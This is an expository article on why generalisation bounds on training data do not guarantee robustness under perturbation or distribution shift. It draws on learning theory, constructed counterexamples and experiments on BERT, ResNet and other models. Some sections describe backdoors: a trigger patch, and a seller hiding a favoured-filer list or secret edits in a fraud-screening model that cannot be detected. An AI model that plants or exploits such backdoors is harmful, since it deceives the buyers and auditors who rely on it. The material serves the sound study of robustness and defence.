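# Why guarantees on training data do not cover perturbed inputs, and what continuity and density assumptions add

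## What does a guarantee on the training distribution promise?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model fitted to a finite set of examples will do on other examples. Its central results, generalisation bounds, limit the gap between the model's error on a sample and its average error over the population the sample came from. Robustness research studies how the model behaves when noise, an attacker or changes in the world have altered its inputs since training. The two fields share most of their vocabulary, so readers can easily mistake a generalisation bound for a guarantee of robustness.

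In the standard setting described in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025), an example consists of an input $x$ (such as an image, a patient's record or a piece of text) and a label $y$, the right answer. A fixed but unknown probability distribution $P$, the training distribution, generates the examples independently. A model $h$ turns an input into a prediction $h(x)$, and a loss function scores the prediction against the label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. We can compute the measured error $\hat{L}(h)$, the average loss on a sample of $n$ examples, but we cannot observe the true error $L(h)$, the average loss over all of $P$.

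### One model and a fresh test set

Suppose a developer has finished a model and tries it on $n$ new examples that played no part in building it. Each example yields a loss between 0 and 1. The losses are independent, and the mean of each is $L(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, says that the average of $n$ such numbers falls short of its mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Call that probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

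$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat{L}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(20)/20{,}000} \approx 0.0122$. Over random draws of the test set, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than about 1.2 percentage points with probability at most 5%. So if a model gets 3% of the test set wrong, its true error is below about 4.2%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many test examples. The margin does not depend on the model's size or the dimension of its inputs, which is why this bound is often the tightest one available for a large network.

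The test examples must not have been used to train or choose the classifier. Seldin describes a developer who tests a nearest-neighbour classifier, dislikes the score, trains a neural network instead and keeps the network because it scored better on the same test set. The network's score is biased because the developer used the test set to choose between the two classifiers.

The proof uses $P$ at the step where the expected value of each test loss equals $L(h)$. The test losses come from examples in the developer's file, whereas $L(h)$ is the average loss over examples the model will receive later, so this step requires both sets of examples to come from the same distribution. If later inputs come from another distribution $Q$, Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it bounds the error over $P$ rather than the error over $Q$, which is the relevant one.

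### Choosing among many models

Training picks a model *because* it does well on the sample, so its error on that sample is biased downwards. The usual repair is to ask for a bound that holds for every candidate at once, including whichever one the training procedure ends up choosing. With $M$ candidates, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each and allow each a failure probability of $\delta/M$. The chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), which is $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every candidate satisfies

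$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat{L}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidate models because it depends on that number only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples, the margin rises from 1.2 percentage points for one model to 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, whose natural logarithm is about 22 million. The margin is then roughly 33, or 3,300 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because the error is always between 0 and 1.

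The first of two refinements replaces the raw count $M$ with the number of distinct ways the models can label the sample, since models that label it identically are interchangeable on that sample. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that the class of models can label in every possible way. For a threshold on a line that answers "yes" to everything right of a cut-off, it is 1, because no cut-off makes the left of two points a "yes" and the right one a "no". For flat separating surfaces in $d$ dimensions, it is $d+1$. When the VC dimension is finite, the number of labellings grows only polynomially with $n$, and a bound follows even for infinitely many models. This bound can be loose. For flat separators of ten-dimensional inputs, Seldin's version gives a margin of about 30 percentage points at 10,000 examples and 3.6 at a million.

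Rademacher complexity, the other replacement, measures how well the class can fit noise. Each example in the sample gets a random plus or minus sign, and we find the model whose losses correlate best with the signs. The complexity is the average of this best correlation over many draws of the signs. If a class can match any pattern of signs, its complexity is high, and a small training error is weak evidence of a small error on new examples. Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the data, so it can be small on an easy distribution.

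All of these bounds still require future inputs to come from $P$. The union bound holds wherever the data come from, but each of the $M$ uses of Hoeffding's inequality requires the expected loss to be the same on training examples and future inputs. The VC proof introduces an imaginary second sample of $n$ examples from $P$, pools the two samples, splits the pool at random, and bounds the chance that some classifier makes a much smaller fraction of errors on one half than on the other. The random split is valid only if each example was equally likely to land in either half. Standard Rademacher arguments also swap examples between two samples, so they require the same assumption.

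A generalisation bound covers future examples only if they come from the same distribution as the training sample. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines such a bound as one that holds for *every* distribution, and theorists accordingly call these results distribution-free, but this means only that the shared distribution $P$ can be anything. Seldin gives the example of a language model that is trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and is then applied to Twitter, where accuracy can drop dramatically though both are in English. He also points to cases where using the model breaks the assumption. For example, a network operator predicts congestion from past traffic and reroutes the traffic in response, which makes the prediction wrong.

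### Perturbations and the distribution they produce

A perturbation is a rule that moves an input $x$ to a new input $x'$, usually by at most some distance $r$. If $x$ has distribution $P$, then the distribution of $x'$ is called the shifted distribution, $Q$. For example, if $P$ is uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the rule adds 0.1, then $Q$ is uniform on $[0.1, 1.1]$, and a tenth of its probability lies where $P$ has none.

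The possible guarantees depend a good deal on where the perturbation rule comes from. Random corruption, such as sensor noise, blur or typing errors, does not depend on the model. If an evaluator can reproduce the corruption and label the results, they can use a fresh corrupted test set to obtain the same test-set bound for $Q$.

A worst-case perturbation does depend on the model. The attacker searches the neighbourhood of each input for the point where the loss is greatest, so two models trained on the same data face different $Q$s. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) shows that the average over $P$ of the worst loss near each input equals the ordinary average loss over the distribution that results from moving each input to its worst point. It also equals the largest average loss over any distribution $Q$ reachable from $P$ by moving no input farther than $r$, as *Adversarial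 Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. An attack on single inputs is therefore a kind of distribution shift in which each input moves at most $r$.

A fixed trigger is the same pattern added to every input, such as a small yellow square in the corner of a photograph. Applying it is simple and requires no search at test time. However, somebody may have altered the training data so that the model learned a special response to the square, called a backdoor. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, distinguish attacks on future inputs from tampering with the training set. Their theory covers only attacks on future inputs, while a backdoor involves both. An evaluator who does not know the pattern also cannot sample from $Q$.

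A population can change naturally, without anyone altering individual inputs, as when a hospital buys a model trained on another city's patients or someone applies a model trained on newspapers to tweets. One can still describe the change as probability moving from $P$ to $Q$, but there may be no small $r$ that limits the movement, and the relation between inputs and labels may change too.

### Support, density and three kinds of error

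A single one-dimensional example illustrates the remaining definitions. Let $P$ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, let the true function be $f(x) = x$, and let the model be $h(x) = x^2$. The error at $x$ is $|x^2 - x|$, which is zero at both ends of the interval and greatest in the middle.

The support of $P$ is the smallest closed region that contains all its probability, here the interval itself. The density is probability per unit of length, here 1 everywhere on the support. A distribution with density $2x$ has the same support, but its density falls to zero at $x = 0$, and the stretch from 0 to 0.1 contains only 1% of its probability. Peng and Yang rule out such low-density regions by assuming that the density stays between two positive constants over the whole support.

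The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function (unrelated to the true error $L(h)$) is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. It is 1 for $f$ and, on this interval, 2 for $h$, which is the slope of $h$ at the right-hand end. A classifier that jumps from "no" to "yes" at a cut-off has no finite Lipschitz constant, so results about Lipschitz models usually concern the continuous score that is compared with the cut-off.

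Average error is the error averaged over $P$. In the example it is 1/6, or about 0.167, and the mean squared error is 1/30. Worst-case error is the largest error anywhere in a region, which in the example is 0.25, at $x = 0.5$.

Adversarial risk lies between the average error and the worst-case error. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1 without leaving the interval, the adversarial risk is the largest error within reach of each input, averaged over $P$. The attacker can move any input between 0.4 and 0.6 to the bad point in the middle and moves the others as close to it as possible, which gives a risk of about 0.207. If the attacker can move inputs by up to 0.5, every input can reach the middle, and the adversarial risk equals the worst-case error. In-distribution bounds apply to the average error, which can be small even when the adversarial risk and the worst-case error are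 large.

### Two meanings of a correct answer

The figure of 0.207 comes from comparing the prediction at the new input with the true function's value there, $f(x')$. Much of the literature instead compares it with the true value at the original input, $f(x)$, on the view that the perturbation should not change the correct answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found both definitions in use, along with a third that considers only whether the prediction changed. The three coincide if the model is right on the original inputs and the true label never changes within the allowed distance. The second condition is reasonable for faint noise on a photograph of a dog, but it fails for a loan rule with an income threshold, where applicants just above and just below the line should get different answers.

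A model's adversarial risk can depend on which answer its output is compared with. A perfect model, $h = f$, has zero adversarial risk when compared with the true function's value at the perturbed input. When compared with the original answer, its risk in the example on the line is 0.1, because the attacker moves the input by 0.1 and the model's output correctly changes with it.

In the other direction, Diochnos and colleagues studied rules on strings of random bits that answer "yes" exactly when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists five bits and the learned one lists forty. The model nearly always answers "no", and an attacker must flip about twenty bits on average to get a "yes", so the model looks robust when judged against the original label. But to make the model wrong at the new input, the attacker only has to switch on the bits the true rule requires while keeping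 the model's answer at "no", which takes at most six flips. This example is a good reason to accept their conclusion that the true label at the new input should be the default in general settings.

In practice, however, a perturbed point tends to keep the original point's label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the original label because labels for perturbed points are usually unavailable. Peng and Yang also measure error against $f(x)$. They note that using the noisy observed label instead increases the average absolute error under attack by at most the average size of the noise.

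For a true function with Lipschitz constant $L$ the two conventions cannot drift far apart. Moving an input by at most $r$ changes the true answer by at most $Lr$, so

$$|h(x') - f(x)| \;\le\; |h(x') - f(x')| + Lr,$$

and the same holds with the two targets exchanged. In the example $Lr$ is 0.1. The adversarial risk of $x^2$ is 0.207 against the true function's value and about 0.257 against the original answer, which is more than the model's worst-case error at any single point. A bound for one target therefore converts into a bound for the other at a cost of $Lr$. For a classifier whose true label jumps at a boundary there is no finite $L$, and near the boundary the two can disagree completely.

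## Why can a model with a small average error fail on perturbed inputs?

An in-distribution bound limits the model's error averaged over $P$. Many different models have the same small average error, and some of them fail badly on perturbed inputs.

### Inputs outside the support

Let $P$ again be uniform on $[0, 1]$ with true function $f(x) = x$. Model A outputs $x$ for every input, while Model B outputs $x$ for inputs up to 1 and 1,000 for larger inputs. Every input from $P$ lies between 0 and 1, so the two models give identical predictions on any training or test set from $P$, however large, and both have an average error of zero. Suppose a perturbation adds 0.1 to every input. A tenth of the inputs are then above 1, where Model A is still right and Model B is wrong by almost 1,000, so Model B's average error rises from 0 to about 100.

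We could also keep the model fixed and vary the true function $f$. Data from $P$ don't show whether $f$ continues as $x$ above 1, and if it jumped to 1,000 there, Model B would be the right one. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the general point that every possible label for an example outside the training distribution is consistent with the training data. So if a learned representation of the inputs helps on one new distribution, it does worse than predicting from a constant on infinitely many others.

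This construction only works if inputs can leave the support. Peng and Yang rule that out by defining the attacker as someone who must choose a point inside the support. A developer who knew the support could reject anything outside it.

### Rare inputs inside the support

Suppose a classifier fails throughout a region of probability $p$ and is right everywhere else. The probability that it passes $n$ independent tests without error is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% for $n = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.03\%$. So after 10,000 error-free tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 0.03%. This bound is much tighter than the 1.2 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every possible test score. But if $p$ were 0.01%, the classifier would still pass all 10,000 tests 37% of the time.

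A perturbation can move every input into the region where the model fails, which raises the error from 0.03% to 100%. Inputs in that region are more than 3,000 times as likely under the perturbed distribution $Q$ as under the original distribution $P$. For example, suppose one ordinary photograph in 10,000 has a small yellow square in its corner, and a classifier gets all of those photographs wrong. A test set of 10,000 photographs probably contains one of them or none. But if someone pastes the square onto every photograph, the classifier gets them all wrong.

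More testing lowers the limit on the region's size but doesn't remove the problem. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million error-free tests, and every perturbed input can still fall in a region of that size.

The attacker can only exploit errors close to the original input. If the failure region is a single interval of length 0.0003 in the middle of $[0, 1]$, an attacker who can change inputs by at most 0.01 can move only about 2% of them into it. For a model on $[0, 1]$ to fail nearly everywhere under small perturbations, its errors must be spread across the interval.

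### Fifty spikes

Let $P$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$ and let the true function be 0 everywhere. The model also outputs 0, except on 50 triangular spikes centred at $0.01, 0.03, 0.05, \ldots, 0.99$. Each spike has height 1 and a base of width $w = 10^{-6}$.

The bases have a total length of $50 \times 10^{-6}$, so the model errs on 0.005% of inputs. At a distance $t$ from the centre of a spike, for $t$ up to $w/2$, the error is $1 - 2t/w$. The contribution of one spike to the mean squared error is therefore

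$$2\int_0^{w/2}\left(1 - \frac{2t}{w}\right)^2 dt \;=\; \frac{w}{3},$$

and all 50 together give $50w/3 \approx 0.000017$. A developer who tests the model on 10,000 random inputs has a 61% chance of missing every spike and measuring an error of exactly zero.

Neighbouring centres are 0.02 apart, and the outermost ones are 0.01 from the ends of the interval. Every input therefore lies within 0.01 of a centre, where the model outputs 1 and the true value is 0. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.01 can move each one to the nearest centre, so the adversarial risk is 1, which is 60,000 times the mean squared error. The true value is 0 at both the old input and the new one, so the risk is the same whichever we compare the output with.

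An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.001 can reach the centre of a spike from a tenth of the inputs, and the risk is about 0.1. If each input instead moves by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction, its chance of landing on a spike is still at most 0.005%, so a developer who tests the model with random noise probably won't see a problem either.

With $K$ evenly spaced spikes of width $w$, the mean squared error is $Kw/3$, and every input is within $1/(2K)$ of a spike's centre. For any reach $r$ and any small mean squared error $\varepsilon$, setting $K$ to at least $1/(2r)$ and $w$ to $3\varepsilon/K$ gives a model with mean squared error $\varepsilon$ and adversarial risk 1. So no positive level of mean squared error rules out complete failure under perturbations of a given size.

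Peng and Yang keep the uniform inputs and the zero function but let the perturbation size shrink with the number of training examples $n$, as $r = e^{-n}$. They consider an estimator (a rule for fitting a function to data) whose error fails to shrink at about $e^n$ equally spaced points. With 20 training examples, there are about 485 million such points, and a perturbation can move an input by at most about two billionths. These points together have probability zero, so the estimator's mean squared error can still fall at the best possible rate. But a perturbation can move any input to one of them, so the adversarial risk does not go to zero. Peng and Yang conclude that results about average squared error do not directly imply robustness, even to extremely small attacks, and that robustness may need a stronger form of convergence. They also prove how well an estimator designed for robustness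 can do.

In both examples, the data are spread perfectly evenly and the true function is constant, which is as regular as a problem can be. Only the model is irregular, with spikes that have a slope of two million. Assumptions about the data and the true function therefore can't rule out this failure unless something also constrains the model.

### When one region is enough

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single failure region can be close to almost every input, whereas on a line the model needed many spikes to have one near every input. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves a version of this for distributions with "concentration of measure", meaning that slightly enlarging a region of non-negligible probability makes it contain most of the probability. For such distributions, a modest perturbation can move at least half of all inputs into the region where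 the model errs.

The standard illustration, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also uses, is a sphere with inputs spread uniformly over its surface. Among all regions of a given probability, a round cap grows the least when we add every point within a given distance, so a cap gives the attacker's worst case. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 0.01. A cap of probability 0.0003, the failure region that 10,000 error-free tests could not rule out, therefore begins only 0.034 above the equator. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.034 can reach the cap from half of the sphere, and one who can move them by 0.069 can reach it from all but about 3 inputs in 10,000. These moves are short, since two random points on this sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

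The concentration-of-measure argument is more worrying than the example on the line because it doesn't require spikes or hostile design. But it assumes that inputs fill the sphere, and real images or sentences may occupy only small parts of their space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) works through cases on a sphere in 100 dimensions. When one class clusters around a point and the other is spread uniformly, a perturbation of 0.1 can move every input in the clustered class across the boundary. When the two classes cluster around opposite points, a flat boundary halfway between them is quite robust. Concentration of measure is therefore a reason to expect fragile classifiers in high dimensions, but it doesn't prove that every accurate classifier of real data must be fragile.

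### A backdoor as a choice among accurate models

Many models can have a small average error, and an attacker may choose which one is used. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor in terms of this choice. Given a population distribution and a tolerated average loss $\varepsilon_0$, a backdoor is a procedure that adversarially selects one of the many functions with an average loss of at most $\varepsilon_0$, typically one that is accurate on average and does what the attacker wants on chosen inputs. The definition does not mention triggers or tampered training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues maintain that it covers all present and future backdoor attacks.

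Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, and a human auditor looks only at the filings it flags. The company that built it could include a secret list of favoured people whose filings always pass. These filers are a rare region, like the photographs with yellow squares. If one filer in 10,000 is on the list, overall accuracy changes by at most 0.01 percentage points. Or the company could build the model so that every fraudulent filing would pass after some small secret edit, such as changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", and then sell the edits. As in the spike example, every input would have a bad point close by, but here only the company knows where the bad points are.

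The tax authority can easily check the 90% with a fresh random sample of filings. But the result would be consistent with either scheme, so Goldwasser and colleagues also need an assumption about the true population, which they use to remove backdoors without finding them. Detection may be impossible because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can in some cases make the choice so that no feasible computation distinguishes the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

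### Why unlabelled inputs from $Q$ do not suffice

An obvious response is to collect inputs from $Q$. Labels are expensive, but unlabelled inputs are often easy to get. For example, a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere has plenty of records of its own patients. In domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and must predict well on $Q$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions are enough for such a learner to succeed.

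Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions. Under "covariate shift", the distribution of inputs differs between $P$ and $Q$, but the rule connecting inputs to labels is the same. "Closeness" means that $P$ and $Q$ give nearly the same probability to every region on which two models from the learner's class disagree. "Joint accuracy" means that some single model in the class has a low error on both distributions. Earlier work had shown that closeness and joint accuracy together are sufficient. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift, the assumption practitioners most often invoke, cannot replace either of them.

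In their first example, the training inputs are the odd multiples of a small number (say 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on), all with label 0, and the new inputs are the even multiples (0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on). The models are thresholds on the line, so two of them always disagree on an interval. Any interval contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, within half a percentage point, so $P$ and $Q$ are close in the required sense. The perturbation is also very small, because moving each odd point by 0.001 turns it into an even one.

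The even points could all have label 1 or all have label 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no input occurs under both $P$ and $Q$ and so no input can have conflicting labels. The learner also receives exactly the same data in both cases, with label 0 on the odd points and no labels on the even points. Whatever classifier it outputs, the prediction on each even point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the classifier's errors in the two cases add up to 1. In at least one case, the learner therefore has an error of 50% or more with probability at least one half. This holds for every learning algorithm and any sample size, because the learner can use the unlabelled inputs to find where $Q$ puts its probability, but not to find the correct labels there.

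So covariate shift and closeness are not enough without joint accuracy. Another of their theorems keeps joint accuracy but drops closeness. Suppose the training labels on $[0, 1]$ are 1 up to 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 on the last hundredth, where all the new inputs fall. Training and new inputs alternate there as before, so the training labels again don't constrain the new ones. The threshold that best fits the training data predicts 1 up to 0.97 and 0 afterwards, misclassifying the last 1% of the data. A popular remedy is to reweight the training examples to resemble the new inputs. This puts nearly all the weight on the last hundredth, so the fitted model predicts 1 there. If the new inputs have label 1, reweighting cuts the error on them from 100% to zero. If they have label 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The learner cannot determine which case holds, although in either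 case some threshold does well on both distributions.

These are worst-case results, and they don't show that unlabelled data are useless. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which such data provably help and the learner needs no more labelled examples than in ordinary learning. But the learner also needs a very large number of unlabelled examples. Even under very strong assumptions, the total sample size grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

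The odd and even points also suggest that we need an assumption relating the labels of nearby inputs. If the even points have label 1, the true function goes from 0 to 1 and back within a distance of 0.002. We could rule this out if we knew that the function had a Lipschitz constant of, for example, 10, because moving the input by 0.001 could then change the right answer by at most 0.01. Covariate shift only requires each input to have the same label rule under $P$ and $Q$, so it doesn't limit how much the answer can change between neighbouring inputs.

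### Training does not choose at random

All these models are contrived. Gradient descent doesn't pick at random from the functions with a small average error, and nobody expects it to produce fifty spikes a millionth wide when every training label is 0. This bias is probably a large part of why networks work as well as they do, but the bounds don't depend on it. The test-set bound holds for the spiked model exactly as it does for the flat one, and a bound over a whole class holds for every model in the class. Anyone who relies on training to avoid the bad models is adding an assumption about the training procedure, and that assumption needs separate justification.

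Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, make the assumption explicit. They think worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare problems, so they start from a probability distribution over possible problems, each consisting of a $P$, a $Q$ and a true function. The best learner updates this distribution on the data and uses the result to predict. But even infinitely many examples reveal only $P$, $Q$ and the true function's values on the support of $P$. Every function that agrees with those values and had some prior probability remains possible, so predictions outside that support depend on the prior.

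Theorists have found cases where gradient descent does not favour robust models. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer networks with the ReLU activation, which outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise. They used data that form clusters in $d$ dimensions, with distances between clusters of the order of $\sqrt{d}$. They show that a robust network exists, one whose answer changes only under perturbations also of the order of $\sqrt{d}$. But once gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches a low enough training loss, it tends towards a network that is accurate on new examples but changes its answer under much smaller perturbations. The perturbation depends on the data distribution rather than on the particular input or network, so an attacker can reuse it. Making the network wider does not remove this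 weakness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already found the same bias, though only with a cap on the number of training examples.

The bias can also favour robustness. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version of it and proved that gradient flow then reaches a network that is both accurate and robust. These results all concern shallow networks on idealised data, so they don't settle what happens in a large model. They do show that training on a given dataset can favour networks that are accurate but not robust, and that changing the activation function can make it favour robust ones. A buyer can't rely on this bias, because the seller may have chosen the model's weights by some other procedure.

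## Do trained networks fail in this way?

Nobody trained the spiked model, so it can't show how often ordinary training produces something similar. To find out, researchers repeat one training run many times, changing only details that shouldn't matter, and compare the resulting models on ordinary and shifted data.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran this experiment on the language model BERT. They fine-tuned 100 copies (trained them further for one task) on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier added on top.

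On new pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. A developer would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set on which certain shallow rules give wrong answers. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, so "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would give 50%, because there are only two possible answers: the first sentence implies the second, or it doesn't.

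Some failures hardly varied between copies. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", but even the best copy got only 4% of such passive sentences right. Training several copies and keeping the best one would help with swapped subjects but not with passives.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the training loss has many equally good minima, and that the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used syntax and the copies that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins (regions of low loss with higher loss between them).

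BERT is small and old by current standards, so its scores don't show what language models can do now. The experiment matters because the copies behaved differently even though nearly everything was held fixed.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is "underspecified" if it can return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from $P$. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at the start and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But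 at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second.

They then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took a larger network, BiT, which had already been trained on 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it 30 times. The shifted tests used copies of the ImageNet test photographs at the highest level of corruption, and ObjectNet, which contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

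| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a run's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones. However, the fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% is far larger than the differences between runs. All 50 networks did badly on pixelated images, so underspecification explains the differences between them but not most of the fall. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally accurate models, so the full spread could be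 wider.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Although there were only 287 images from the new camera, sampling noise is unlikely to explain this ($p = 0.007$). They also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable variants. All did about equally well on British participants, but their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on non-British participants.

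D'Amour and colleagues separate these cases from failures in which the wrong rule improves accuracy on the training data. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks predict cancer in the training data, so the most accurate model on $P$ has to use them, and every retrained copy would have the same fault.

### Accuracy on the line

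These experiments compare models with nearly equal accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found much more regularity in *Accuracy on the Line*, where they compared models of very different accuracy. They trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on an ordinary one. For many natural shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

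$R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, measures how well the line fits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a new test set that other researchers had assembled in nearly the same way, $R^2$ was 0.997 across 1,060 models. It was 0.990 for simulated fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, with each model scored on the region where it did worst. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.881 among networks first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among those trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

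Accuracy still fell under these shifts, often by a lot. A tight line means the fall is predictable from the results of other models, which isn't evidence that the models are robust. It is also compatible with underspecification, because a line through models of widely different accuracy can fit very well even if two models with the same ordinary accuracy differ under shift.

The plots use a "probit" scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction $a$ of the probability to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3.1. A rising straight line on the raw scale would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible for an accuracy, whereas the probit scale has no upper limit. The step from 97.7% to 99.9% is also large on the probit scale, which is reasonable because it removes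 most of the remaining errors.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why such lines appear. Suppose there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs in class $y$ follow a normal distribution around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 is then right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift replace $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and replace $\sigma$ by $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting the new values gives

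$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and an accuracy of 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The second term differs between classifiers, but $\theta\cdot\Delta$ behaves like one coordinate of a random point on the sphere discussed earlier, so it is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. The simulation uses 100,000 dimensions, which makes this 0.3% of the largest possible value of $\theta\cdot\Delta$.

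The argument assumes that $\Delta$ is unrelated to the classifier. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta = -\theta$, which makes the second term $-\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$ in any number of dimensions. This lowers the chosen classifier's accuracy but may hardly affect another classifier that was just as good. D'Amour and colleagues found that, in a simplified neural network with random first-layer weights, a small shift aimed at one network roughly tripled its mean squared error but barely affected an equally accurate network with different random weights. Accuracy on the line is therefore reassuring about changes that arise independently of the model, but not about attacks.

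A developer also needs to know where the line is, which takes labelled data from $Q$. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes using the rate at which two networks agree with each other, which can be measured without labels and also follows a line when accuracy does. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this works almost perfectly when the data contain no spurious correlation, meaning a feature that happens to predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. When there was one, the relation between accuracies became curved and agreement lay above accuracy, so a developer relying on agreement would tend to overestimate accuracy.

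### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The worst was Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. A milder exception was random noise on CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when the noise was independent across pixels but 0.93 when it had the same correlations between pixels as the images, a difference the simple theory predicts.

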